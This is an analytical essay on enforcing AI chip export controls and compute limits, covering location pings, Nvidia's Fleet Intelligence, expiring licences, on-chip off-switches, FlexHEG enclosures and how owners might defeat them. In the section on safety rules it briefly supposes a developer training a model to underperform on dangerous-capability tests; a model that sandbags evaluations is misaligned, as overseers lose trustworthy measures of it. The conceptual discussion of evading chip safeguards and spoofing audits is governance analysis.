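Some lawful data centres stay offline for security. The Center for AI Safety says the Chip Security Act would let them use periodic on-site audits instead of online location checks. This exception is sensible, but a smuggler's shell company could also claim it, so auditors would need to actually make the visits.

### The CSET study

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The study examines whether location checks would help enforce export controls. It concludes that location verification is feasible, at a significant cost, and would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also says the method has serious shortcomings that "have received insufficient attention to date".

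The study compares methods by four criteria. Roughly, someone other than the owner must be able to confirm the result (verifiability), the result must be precise enough to use (accuracy), it must be hard for a dishonest owner to fake (security), and officials must be able to repeat the check later (repeatability).

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Feldgoise, lists the five kinds of method the researchers considered. Three are inspections in person, by mail or by video. The other two are inventory-management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies, or "pings". Only pings and in-person inspections met all four of the researchers' criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

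The verdict on GPS matches Brass and Aarne's. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that video is also easy to distrust now, because an owner could use AI to fake a feed. Even in-person visits can fail. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, describes owners who send the real chips elsewhere and pass audits by showing replica servers that don't work. An inspector could defeat that trick by making each chip sign a fresh challenge during the visit, since a replica wouldn't have the chip's key. Pings and inspections are therefore more useful together than alone.

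The CSET researchers compared the two methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody has tried either method on a large number of smuggled chips. But it is plausible, because a server can check another thousand chips at almost no cost, while inspectors have to travel to see them. CSET would use inspections mainly to follow up leads from the pings.

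CSET prefers a centralised system because a chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. If each owner had to report on its own chips, a smuggler who acquired some would be responsible for reporting on them. CSET therefore wants one body to know where every chip should be and to check that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

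If the government requires location checks, CSET recommends initially letting companies use any method that meets all four criteria. After a trial period, BIS would either choose one method or keep the rules flexible. The choice would be narrow because the study found only two methods that qualify, and the trial would mostly compare different ways of running a ping system. That comparison could be valuable, because details such as the number of landmarks and the treatment of chips that don't respond might matter more than the basic technique.

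One shortcoming is precision. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal covers that distance and returns in about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays can blur the result. The error hardly matters for checking whether a chip in Malaysia has gone to China. But a ping could not reliably show whether a chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, and it could not show which of two neighbouring data centres held the chip. If an owner moved chips from an approved building to an unapproved one in the same city, only an inspector would be likely to notice.

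A more serious problem is an adversary with enough money and skill to fake a permitted location, which Voltgrid News says is possible, for example with a copied key. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much. He also said that enforcement could not stop smuggling completely, and that the aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings. By that standard, a check can be worthwhile even if it is easy to evade once, because a ring that moves thousands of chips has to evade it every time.

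### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The location tool already in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, which the chipmaker Nvidia announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor how their chips perform in different data centres and can also indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from communication delays and from telemetry, the data that servers routinely record about how they run. The tool also uses attestation.

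Nvidia at first let customers decide whether to use the tool, but that has changed for some of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced its requirement for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It has announced none for American cloud companies or for firms that buy chips for their own use. Martin notes that the tool is free, so customers have no reason to refuse it because of its price.

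Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which shows that location reporting can work on a large scale with willing customers. It is much weaker evidence that reporting would work against smuggling, because the people who hold smuggled chips have no reason to install the tool. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

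Nvidia's location-checking software differs from an enforcement tool mainly in who controls it. The customer runs the software and uses the results to satisfy BIS when BIS audits it. In CSET's design, an independent body would run the servers and would notice if a chip stopped responding, even if its owner didn't report it. Nvidia also has an interest in the result, because it profits from the sales the tool is supposed to police. It has not said when the new requirement begins, which chips it covers, or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses, and its announcement doesn't mention shutting down chips that fail the check. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

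Chip age is another limit. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that the attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Both are newer than the H100, so the tool may offer weaker proof of identity for many chips already sold. This seems to be a limit of the product more than of the older hardware. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s. The chips already have the necessary communication hardware, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to let them exchange messages with landmarks.

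Fleet Intelligence could become the basis of an enforcement system without much new technology. Nvidia would have to open it to an outside operator, extend it to every exported chip and agree on what happens when a chip fails to respond. Most of that work is administrative. Until it is done, the tool will mainly help honest customers prove that they are following the rules, which has some value because it leaves inspectors with fewer places to visit.

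### Chips used from another country

Location checks cannot catch the remote use that Tim Scott complained of at the Senate hearing, because the rented chips have not moved. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is meaningful only in context. It also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because they sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque installations.

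The point about feasibility is weak. Enforcement doesn't need real-time tracking, since a check every few days or weeks would expose most diversions, and a complicated installation mostly adds delay. The point about context is correct, and CSET agrees that pings cannot show who is using a chip. It also applies to cloud rental, a large and growing business that the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls "a path of least resistance" for buyers whom the export rules exclude. Nvidia's new requirement applies to the companies that rent out chips, where a chip's location reveals the least about its user.

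Smuggling is too large a problem for that to be a strong reason to give up on location checks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. The research group's median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. If location checks had prevented half of that smuggling, China would have had about a sixth less AI computing power at home.

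Chinese developers might have made up the difference by renting computing power abroad, though. If they could rent as much as they wanted at a similar price, location checks would change where they did their computing but not how much they did. The benefit of the checks therefore depends partly on separate rules about who may rent.

There would still be some benefit, because governments can do more about a rented chip than about a smuggled one. A rented chip has an operator with an address who can identify customers, keep records and cut customers off if a regulator orders it. American officials can do very little about a chip once it is in China. A developer that rents chips also has to put its software and data on someone else's machines, and can lose access in the middle of a training run.

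The US government has begun to regulate chip rental directly. A November 2026 Commerce Department rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Martin reports that the new remote-access rules affect countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia says it will apply the rules worldwide.

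Location checks would support such rules, since a licence for a particular data centre means little if the chips can be secretly moved elsewhere. But pings can't locate a chip precisely enough to distinguish one building from the next, so an inspector would have to confirm that the chips were in the licensed one. Neither check would show who was logged in. For that, a regulator would need the operator's customer records, which a dishonest operator could falsify. The records could also be wrong if a customer hid its identity from the operator by renting through a front company.

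## Limiting what a chip can be used for

Customer records and location checks can show officials who has a chip and where it is, but they don't stop anyone from using it for a prohibited computation. Engineers have proposed several ways to build limits on use into the hardware, the simplest of which is a licence that expires.

### Offline licences

An offline licence is a signed file from the regulator that names one chip and includes a serial number and an allowance of use. O'Gara and colleagues explain that each of these details blocks a way of cheating. Naming the chip stops the owner from copying the licence to other chips. The chip accepts only serial numbers higher than the last one it used, so the owner can't load the same licence twice.

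The chip's meter could count operations, energy or data sent to memory. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) favours counting the ticks of the chip's internal clock, which are easy to record and roughly track the arithmetic done in training. A chip running at 1.7 billion ticks a second makes about 4.4 × 10^15 ticks in a month. A RAND design that Ansari describes would slow the chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed when the allowance runs out.

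Regulators need licences that expire because they can't reliably order a distant chip to stop. The owner controls every cable to the chip and could block the order. Withholding the next licence stops the chip even if it is offline, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" for AI development. Lawful owners of isolated data centres could still renew by carrying the new licence in on a storage device or using a cable that lets data in but not out.

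An allowance measured in clock ticks doesn't expire on a set date, though. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that an owner could secretly leave chips idle and save the allowance for later. A government planning to leave a treaty might build up several months of unlicensed computing this way. To counter this, regulators could require reports of use, or the chip could have a protected clock that keeps running when the power is off.

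A basic version needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement* estimated that a chip could support licensing within a year if it had three fairly common features: a check on firmware signatures, secure memory that keeps its contents without power, and rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. Intel already has a similar system, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock extra functions in its processors.

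Engineers still have to show that owners can't interfere with the meter or the slowdown, and that a regulator can renew licences for hundreds of thousands of chips without interrupting lawful work. A smuggler can also keep the old firmware by not installing the update, since rollback protection has no effect until the update is installed. The method is therefore most useful on chips that ship with the requirement already loaded.

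*Resourced Authority* (2026) observes that whoever holds the key that signs the licences controls the system. A thief with that key could issue unlimited licences. If someone destroyed every copy of it, all the chips would eventually stop working permanently.

### Off-switches built into the silicon

A firmware licence depends on one check in one part of the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of separate checks instead. Each would sit in a "security block", a tiny circuit that also performs some essential function, such as addition or routing data. A block works as follows:

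1. It generates a random number, which the chip passes to the licensing authority through the owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its stored allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops performing its function.

To use an unlicensed chip, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. This makes theft less attractive, but after a power cut a data centre could not resume work until it had new licences for every block in every chip.

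Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. If a million chips had a thousand blocks each, and each block's licence were renewed twice a day, the authority would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second, which a small group of servers could do.

Compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers already exist, but nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI chip built around them in this way. A chipmaker would have to fit the circuits into its layout without slowing the chip, and route every data path through several of them. They cannot be added to existing chips. Faulty circuits could disable lawful chips, and a software update could not change them. Operators of isolated data centres might also object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip, because somebody could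 hide stolen data in them.

### Limits on the links between chips

In RAND's "fixed set" design, a group of chips, called a pod, can exchange data at full speed but has only a slow connection to anything outside, which makes it difficult to train one model on thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which a regulator sets how many chips may connect and can change the limit later.

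One proposal would limit data transfer outside a pod of chips to 1 gigabyte a second, which Ansari traces to a BIS request for comment. The H100's fastest links carry 900 gigabytes a second. One training step for a model with a trillion parameters produces roughly 2 terabytes of updates. Sending them out of the pod would take about 2 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second and more than half an hour at 1.

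Each chip would need a secure identity and a way to refuse data from chips outside its permitted group. Chips could do this by encrypting everything they send, with the key given only to approved chips. The H100 has encryption hardware for its connection to the host computer but would probably need more for its fastest links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting those links would use about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power.

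Data-centre software can already list which chips are connected, but the operator controls that software. According to Ansari, no existing chip enforces the limit. Ansari also finds no published analysis of where to set the speed limit so that it prevents the largest training runs but spares legitimate scientific computing. Pod size involves a similar compromise, because a pod has to be large enough to run finished models, but larger pods make it easier to train a new model by combining a few of them.

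Repairs are another difficulty. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a replacement would be outside the fixed set unless someone could securely add it. A procedure for adding replacements would also give someone trying to cheat a way to add chips.

### Counting computation

Enforcing a cap such as 10^26 operations per model requires a reliable count of those operations. Counting them on a single chip is the easier part. The H100 already records its operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but its designers meant these counters for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware.

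Adding the counts from many chips is harder because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, even though the two chips did only 3,000 operations in total.

Petrie and Aarne's solution puts a trusted device on each chip's data path. It keeps a separate count for every chip that has contributed to the work, and sends the whole list along with the data. The receiving device compares the two lists and keeps the higher figure for each chip:

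Lᵢ = max(Lᵢ, Lᵢ′), and the total is Σᵢ Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the receiver's count for chip i, and Lᵢ′ is the count that arrived with the data. In the example, A correctly ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. Even with a million chips, the list takes only about 30 megabytes.

The method has to deal with data from outside the system, because a developer could otherwise stop just below the limit, copy out the partly trained model and reload it as ordinary data, restarting the count at zero. An auditor could prevent this by inspecting new data and certifying where it came from. Alternatively, the devices could refuse any large file less than three months old. A developer trying to reach 10^27 operations under a cap of 10^26 would then need ten runs with three-month gaps between them, which would take more than two years.

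Both remedies would inconvenience honest developers, who constantly bring in new data. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat training data written by models. If everything that contributed to a result is counted, the total for a small model trained on a large model's answers could include the large model's total.

Putting a trusted device on every chip's data path is still a proposal. If some of the work happens on chips without the device, the system's total will be too low unless it also accounts for those chips' results when they arrive.

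### FlexHEG

In FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, that device would be the guarantee processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. It could in principle carry out any of the mechanisms above.

The most secure place for the guarantee processor is on the AI chip itself, but putting it there requires the chipmaker's help and probably years of work. Petrie and Aarne think outsiders could make faster progress with the network card, which handles traffic between servers. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon puts its own cards in Nvidia's racks. But traffic on the fastest links between chips doesn't pass through the card. To check work that uses those links, the guarantee processor would have to read the chips' memory, and a skilled owner might be able to falsify the readings.

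The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the AI chip. The developer would declare each operation, and the processor would repeat a random sample to see whether the answers matched. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it fast enough to check one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about half a per cent of the total.

The enclosure could surround a single chip, a server or a whole rack. If the aim is only to prove what the chips have done, and inspectors can visit, the enclosure only has to show traces of being opened. If a rule must stay in force against the owner's wishes, the enclosure must also disable the chips inside when someone breaks in, for example by sending a damaging voltage through them. This would require a battery, because the owner could otherwise cut the power first.

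IBM and Private Machines already sell small security processors in enclosures with the highest US government rating for physical protection. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. A large enclosure that holds several chips is easier to design around standard equipment, but if one chip fails, the operator must either break the seal or do without that chip.

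New rules would arrive as firmware updates. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if at least k of n named parties had signed it, so any n − k + 1 of them could block it. With five governments and a threshold of four, any two could block an update. Owners might ignore an update they disliked, so each operating licence could specify the oldest firmware version allowed. If licences lasted three months, owners could delay a new rule by at most three months.

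*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers a range of possible rule-makers, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. To reassure a competitor, an owner might voluntarily accept a rule for a fixed period that it couldn't cancel early. A national regulator is the obvious choice for domestic safety rules. Under a treaty, several governments would probably need to sign a rule, so that none could impose one on the others.

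If four of the five governments must also sign every operating licence, any two can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. FlexHEG's designers suggest a minimum set of rights that no one could revoke, such as permission to run small clusters or approved models without a licence. But regulators couldn't reliably force owners to install a correction to those rights, so a loophole in them might be permanent.

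### The 2024 prototype aim

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo whose August version set out the research programme, said that a "consolidated R&D effort" could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Its target for every part was at least level 7 on the standard nine-point technology readiness scale, which requires a prototype demonstrated in realistic working conditions.

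Public results fall well short of a sealed processor that can stop a training run. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which existed by April 2025 and takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Such measurements can help identify the type of work the chip is doing. In April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG among the mechanisms that lack a working prototype, and it appears that no one has publicly demonstrated a complete system since.

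Missing the date is only weak evidence that the engineering is too hard, because the effort was small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists a funding round of $4.1 million for this research. The largest grant, $1.2 million, went to the engineering firm Amodo Design, and TamperSec received $461,000. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a working version needs $10 million to $100 million. Their staffing estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts into a system that works in a data centre.

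Finding out whether the design works would be fairly cheap for an industry in which a single data centre costs billions of dollars. AI systems that write software could shorten some of the work, though chip manufacturing and physical tests would still take time.

FlexHEG's proponents came to expect less of the technology, which is more informative than the missed date. The 2024 memo said it would remove the need for chip registers, location tracking and human inspections. By April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* had concluded that early versions would in practice need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of who owned the chips and where they were. It also said a device was unlikely to be able to check compliance fully automatically.

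### Why safety is harder to check than location

A location rule depends on where a chip is, which a timed reply can establish whatever the owner intends. Safety rules are harder to enforce because they depend on what a computation is for, and the chip only has access to the arithmetic. An AI model that searches software for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

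The scale of training adds to the problem, because one chip among 100,000 handles a tiny part of the work, which may look like ordinary matrix multiplication on its own. The guarantee processors therefore have to share records. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing each chip's operations would take about 10 kilobytes a second. For 100,000 chips that is a gigabyte a second, too much for each processor to keep a full copy for long, so they would have to summarise the records as they went.

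A licence avoids this complexity by limiting how many operations a chip can perform, whatever their purpose. If a regulator allowed each of a company's 100,000 H100s 10^21 operations, training would use up the total of 10^26 in about a month, and so would answering customers' questions.

Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic could also look for forbidden work, but a chip owner who has a copy of the software can keep altering the work until it passes the check. Secrecy might help against a company, but the software is difficult to keep secret from a state, and impossible to keep secret under a treaty that lets every party inspect the mechanism. After a false alarm, a developer might have to reveal commercial secrets to prove its innocence.

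Examining the program before it runs cannot always reveal what it will do. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour will have a given non-trivial property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI chips, whose programs are fairly regular. They would avoid the problem by recording operations as the chip performs them.

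Some safety rules can still be made precise enough for hardware to check. A guarantee processor could confirm that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations, that it used only files on an approved list, or that the developer ran a particular test on a particular model. Researchers have used existing security features to build a prototype that lets an outsider test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer.

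A rule that a model must be safe is harder to enforce, because nobody has a definition of safety that a processor could apply. The rule could instead require a test for dangerous capabilities, but the test may miss them, and a developer might train the model to do badly on it on purpose. Developers could also get around a size limit by dividing a system into smaller networks that each stay under it and then combining them. The combined system would probably be less capable, but a regulator would have to set the limit lower to allow for this.

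### Chips already sold

Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip carries a mechanism, and that nobody can add it to older ones. Let S be the world's stock of AI computing power on that date. If the stock multiplies by g each year and no chips are retired, it will be S·g^t after t years. The older chips still provide S, so the uncovered share is

S / (S·g^t) = g^(−t)

If g = 2, a quarter of the stock is uncovered after two years. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, which makes g = 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. The estimate dates from 2025 at the latest and excludes other makers' chips, so it is only a rough guide to growth worldwide.

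| Years after the requirement begins | Uncovered share if g = 2 | Uncovered share if g = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 13% | 8% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% |

Delay enlarges the stock of chips without the mechanism, which the falling percentages don't show. If engineers need three years to build the mechanism into new chips, and the stock grows 2.3 times a year, the uncovered stock will be about twelve times as large when the requirement begins as it is now. Its share of all chips will then fall at the same rate as it would have without the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated FlexHEG hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development. Changing the designs would take one to four years of that, and the old chips would take the rest to become uncompetitive.

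However, uncompetitive chips still work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects a significant part of the world's computing capacity to remain outside any such regime during the transition. If the uncovered stock were equivalent to 10 million H100s, it would be just as large four years later, even though its share of the world's capacity had fallen to 4 per cent. That is enough for a hundred clusters of 100,000, each able to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

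One of those clusters would need about eight years for a run of 10^28 operations, so old chips would be little use to a developer trying to keep up with rapidly advancing frontier models. But they would be a serious weakness in a rule meant to prevent anyone from ever training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### Better algorithms, dispersed training and other chips

Even a mechanism on every American chip might lose its effect if developers came to need fewer chips or different ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI progress depends less and less on computing power alone. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model more cheaply than its American rivals despite restricted access to chips.

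Better algorithms weaken a fixed safety limit. Suppose they reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 three years from now, and 3,700 H100s could train it in a month. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, and FlexHEG's updatable rules would make that easier. But each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under the rule.

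Developers can also stay below a training limit by training a small model to imitate a larger one, or by using more computation each time they run the finished model. Unlike a cap on training, a licence that covers all of a chip's work would limit this extra computation.

The objection is weaker against export controls, which aim to keep a rival behind. A developer with more chips can usually adopt the same algorithms and keep its advantage. Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek proved that a company can do well with fewer chips, though it might do better with more.

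Dispersed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several distant sites, mainly threatens limits on links. The sites cope with slow links by combining their results less often. In the earlier example, the slow link took half an hour to pass on one set of updates. If the pods exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the transfer would add an average of about 4 seconds to each step. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion settings this way over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, but the method is improving quickly, so it would be risky to spend years redesigning a chip only to slow the links.

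O'Gara and colleagues expect licences to be less affected, since a chip uses up its allowance wherever it is. Petrie and Aarne's counting method could also work across distant sites, because the list of contributions is sent with the data, but it would still need trusted hardware at every site.

Chips from makers outside the system would set a lower limit on the uncovered share. If a fraction c of new computing power carries the mechanism, the uncovered share after t years is

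g^(−t) + (1 − c)(1 − g^(−t))

The uncovered stock consists of chips made before the mechanism was introduced and new chips made without it. If 80 per cent of new chips had the mechanism and the total stock grew 2.3-fold each year, about 23 per cent of the stock would be uncovered after four years, and the share would never fall below 20 per cent.

Where those chips are located matters more than the worldwide figure. A government that wanted to cap training by companies in its territory could require the mechanism in every AI chip sold there, whoever made it. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are all designing their own chips, so the rule would have to work with several designs. The companies would still be subject to the law.

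American rules cannot do the same for chips that China designs and makes for itself. A mechanism on exported chips could restrict only the computing power that China gets from abroad, and that share would shrink as Chinese production grew. A state that makes its own chips could also leave a treaty gradually by going back to producing them without the mechanism. FlexHEG's designers therefore expect international monitoring of all the relevant chip factories, including China's.

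## Whether the safeguards survive an owner who wants to defeat them

A mechanism that limits an AI chip has to keep working in a building that belongs to the party it limits. People who doubt hardware enforcement start from that fact, and their argument runs as follows:

1. The owner has the chip in hand and can work on it in private.
2. No commercial chip has withstood skilled attackers with physical access for long.
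3. Once an owner has defeated a chip's protections, the chip no longer enforces anything.
4. Enforcement through hardware is therefore infeasible.

The premises hold fairly well for a single chip. But a regulator has to worry about many thousands of chips, and an attack that works on one may not be worth repeating on the rest.

### Who has the chip

Chipmakers developed the security features in today's AI chips mainly for cloud computing, where the data center's owner wants them to work. The features protect a customer's data from other customers and from intruders who get in over the network. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early case for building rules into chips, acknowledged that companies don't usually design these features to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Ansari cites a RAND study that similarly found that the H100's protections make cheating somewhat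 more expensive but leave the GPU itself open to physical attack.

The first premise is weaker for rented chips. A developer that rents computing power never touches the hardware, and only the cloud operator could open a server. The operator might help a large customer cheat, but it would risk its own business for someone else's benefit. The premise is also weaker if inspectors can visit, because the owner is then not entirely alone with the chips. It holds fully for smuggled chips, which no inspector will ever see.

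### The record of hardware security

The most detailed support for the second premise comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the July 2025 working paper that found severe security problems with on-chip checks. It attributes some of them to company practices that could change. Chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Rewards for reporting a hardware flaw seldom exceed $100,000, even for the most serious flaws, and Nvidia had no reward programme when the paper came out. A company that wanted to free 100,000 chips from a rule could offer many times as much for the same information. Security experts interviewed for the paper also favoured reserving part of the chip for security alone, which leading AI chips did not do, because a small circuit with one purpose is easier to check.

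Security can also reduce a chip's performance, and fixing a flaw can delay a product customers are waiting for. A government may distrust the companies that design and make the chips, especially under a treaty between the United States and China. The people running the data centre may themselves be trying to cheat. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after the chip has left the factory, although they can correct some flaws in firmware.

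The paper illustrates the potential cost of an unrepairable flaw using an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government would be unlikely to order this. It could instead send more inspectors to the affected data centres, or stop relying on the mechanism until the chips became obsolete. But the potential cost makes it risky to require an untested design in every chip, and Nvidia's sales have grown quickly since 2023.

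Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated security features from several leading companies. One of those features had a high security certification, so a certificate is weak evidence that a feature would stop a determined owner. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protecting programs and verifying start-up. A company that searches harder finds more flaws and can fix them before anyone uses them, so that number is less alarming than it looks.

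The iPhone is a counter-example. Removing its restrictions was common in the early and mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update. Apple got better at security and could count on most owners to install its fixes, but the owner of a smuggled AI chip would not install them.

Sealed security processors have also resisted attack better than ordinary chips. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the IBM and Private Machines devices that hold the top US government rating, though researchers defeated an older IBM model. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. The lack of public breaks of the top-rated devices is only modest evidence of strength, because few people outside governments have had much reason to attack them and a state that succeeded would keep quiet.

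The words "for long" in the second premise also matter, because a lock on an AI chip doesn't have to last forever. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for leading AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one goes on sale. A lock that took five years to defeat would outlast most of the chip's value to a developer trying to keep up with the frontier, but one that lasted about fifteen months, as Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did, would not. A permanent ban on training a certain kind of model would need a lock that lasted as long as the chip could run.

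### One chip or a hundred thousand

The third premise is true of one chip at a time. Whether it matters for a whole stock of chips depends on the cost of repeating the attack. Suppose an attack costs F dollars to develop and another c dollars each time somebody uses it. For an owner with N chips, the cost per chip is

F/N + c

In an example with invented prices, a software flaw costs $5 million to find and almost nothing to reuse, so an owner with 100,000 chips can defeat the mechanism for $50 a chip. If the software has no such flaw, the owner must physically alter every chip, which at $3,000 each costs $300 million. At these prices, exploiting a software flaw is cheaper for anyone with more than about 1,700 chips.

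Ansari argues that physical attacks don't scale, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a very capable state. But at invented prices of $30,000 per chip and $3,000 per alteration, altering 100,000 chips would add only $300 million to a $3 billion bill, and a government that badly wanted the chips would pay it. Ansari's conclusion holds only if the true cost of altering each chip is much higher, and Petrie and Aarne say that this cost is difficult to estimate.

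Breakage could raise this cost. If one attempt in five ruins the chip, the extra cost of each working chip is (3,000 + 0.2 × 30,000) ÷ 0.8, or $11,250. This is part of the case for an enclosure such as FlexHEG's, which can destroy the chip when someone breaks in. Slow work would also help the regulator. If each alteration took eight hours at a specialised workbench, an owner with 50 workbenches would need 22 months of round-the-clock work to alter 100,000 chips, while the chips lost value.

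A weakness defeats a mechanism outright if the manufacturer can't repair it and exploiting it on every chip costs an owner little more than exploiting it on one. A flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code could meet both conditions, as could a backdoor, which is a hidden weakness planted during design or manufacture. Ansari considers backdoors the more serious threat from states, because one backdoor can affect a whole production run. Having to repeat the work on every chip makes cheating more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

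The manufacturer can issue a fix for a flaw in ordinary firmware, but an owner who is already exploiting the flaw has no reason to install it. If the chip needs regular licences, the issuer can require the fix before granting the next one. This helps if the flaw lets the owner falsify a report, but not if it lets the chip run without a licence.

Physically tampering with one chip can also be enough to defeat others if it reveals something they share, such as a key. Designers can prevent this by giving every chip its own secrets. But Petrie and Aarne point out that compromising a single device might let a thief copy a valuable AI model, whereas somebody evading licences might have to alter thousands or millions of chips. A design could therefore be too weak to protect a secret model but strong enough to enforce a limit on training.

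Petrie's proposed off-switch, which puts thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, is an attempt to raise c. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would leave enough room for the defences that payment cards need against physical attack. The blocks would also share a design, so a logical mistake in one would be present in all of them.

If a state plants a backdoor in every chip, inspectors need to find it in only one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how they could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the scans with the declared design. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by examining different layers on different copies. The process is expensive, destroys the chips, and requires the designer to disclose at least the security-related part of the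 design. Even then, Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design could introduce a subtle weakness that would be very hard to guard against.

### Settling for evidence of tampering

Ansari replies to the physical-access argument by saying that, against a state, the chips need only be tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration leaves traces an inspector could find. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt, and most data centres already have the cameras.

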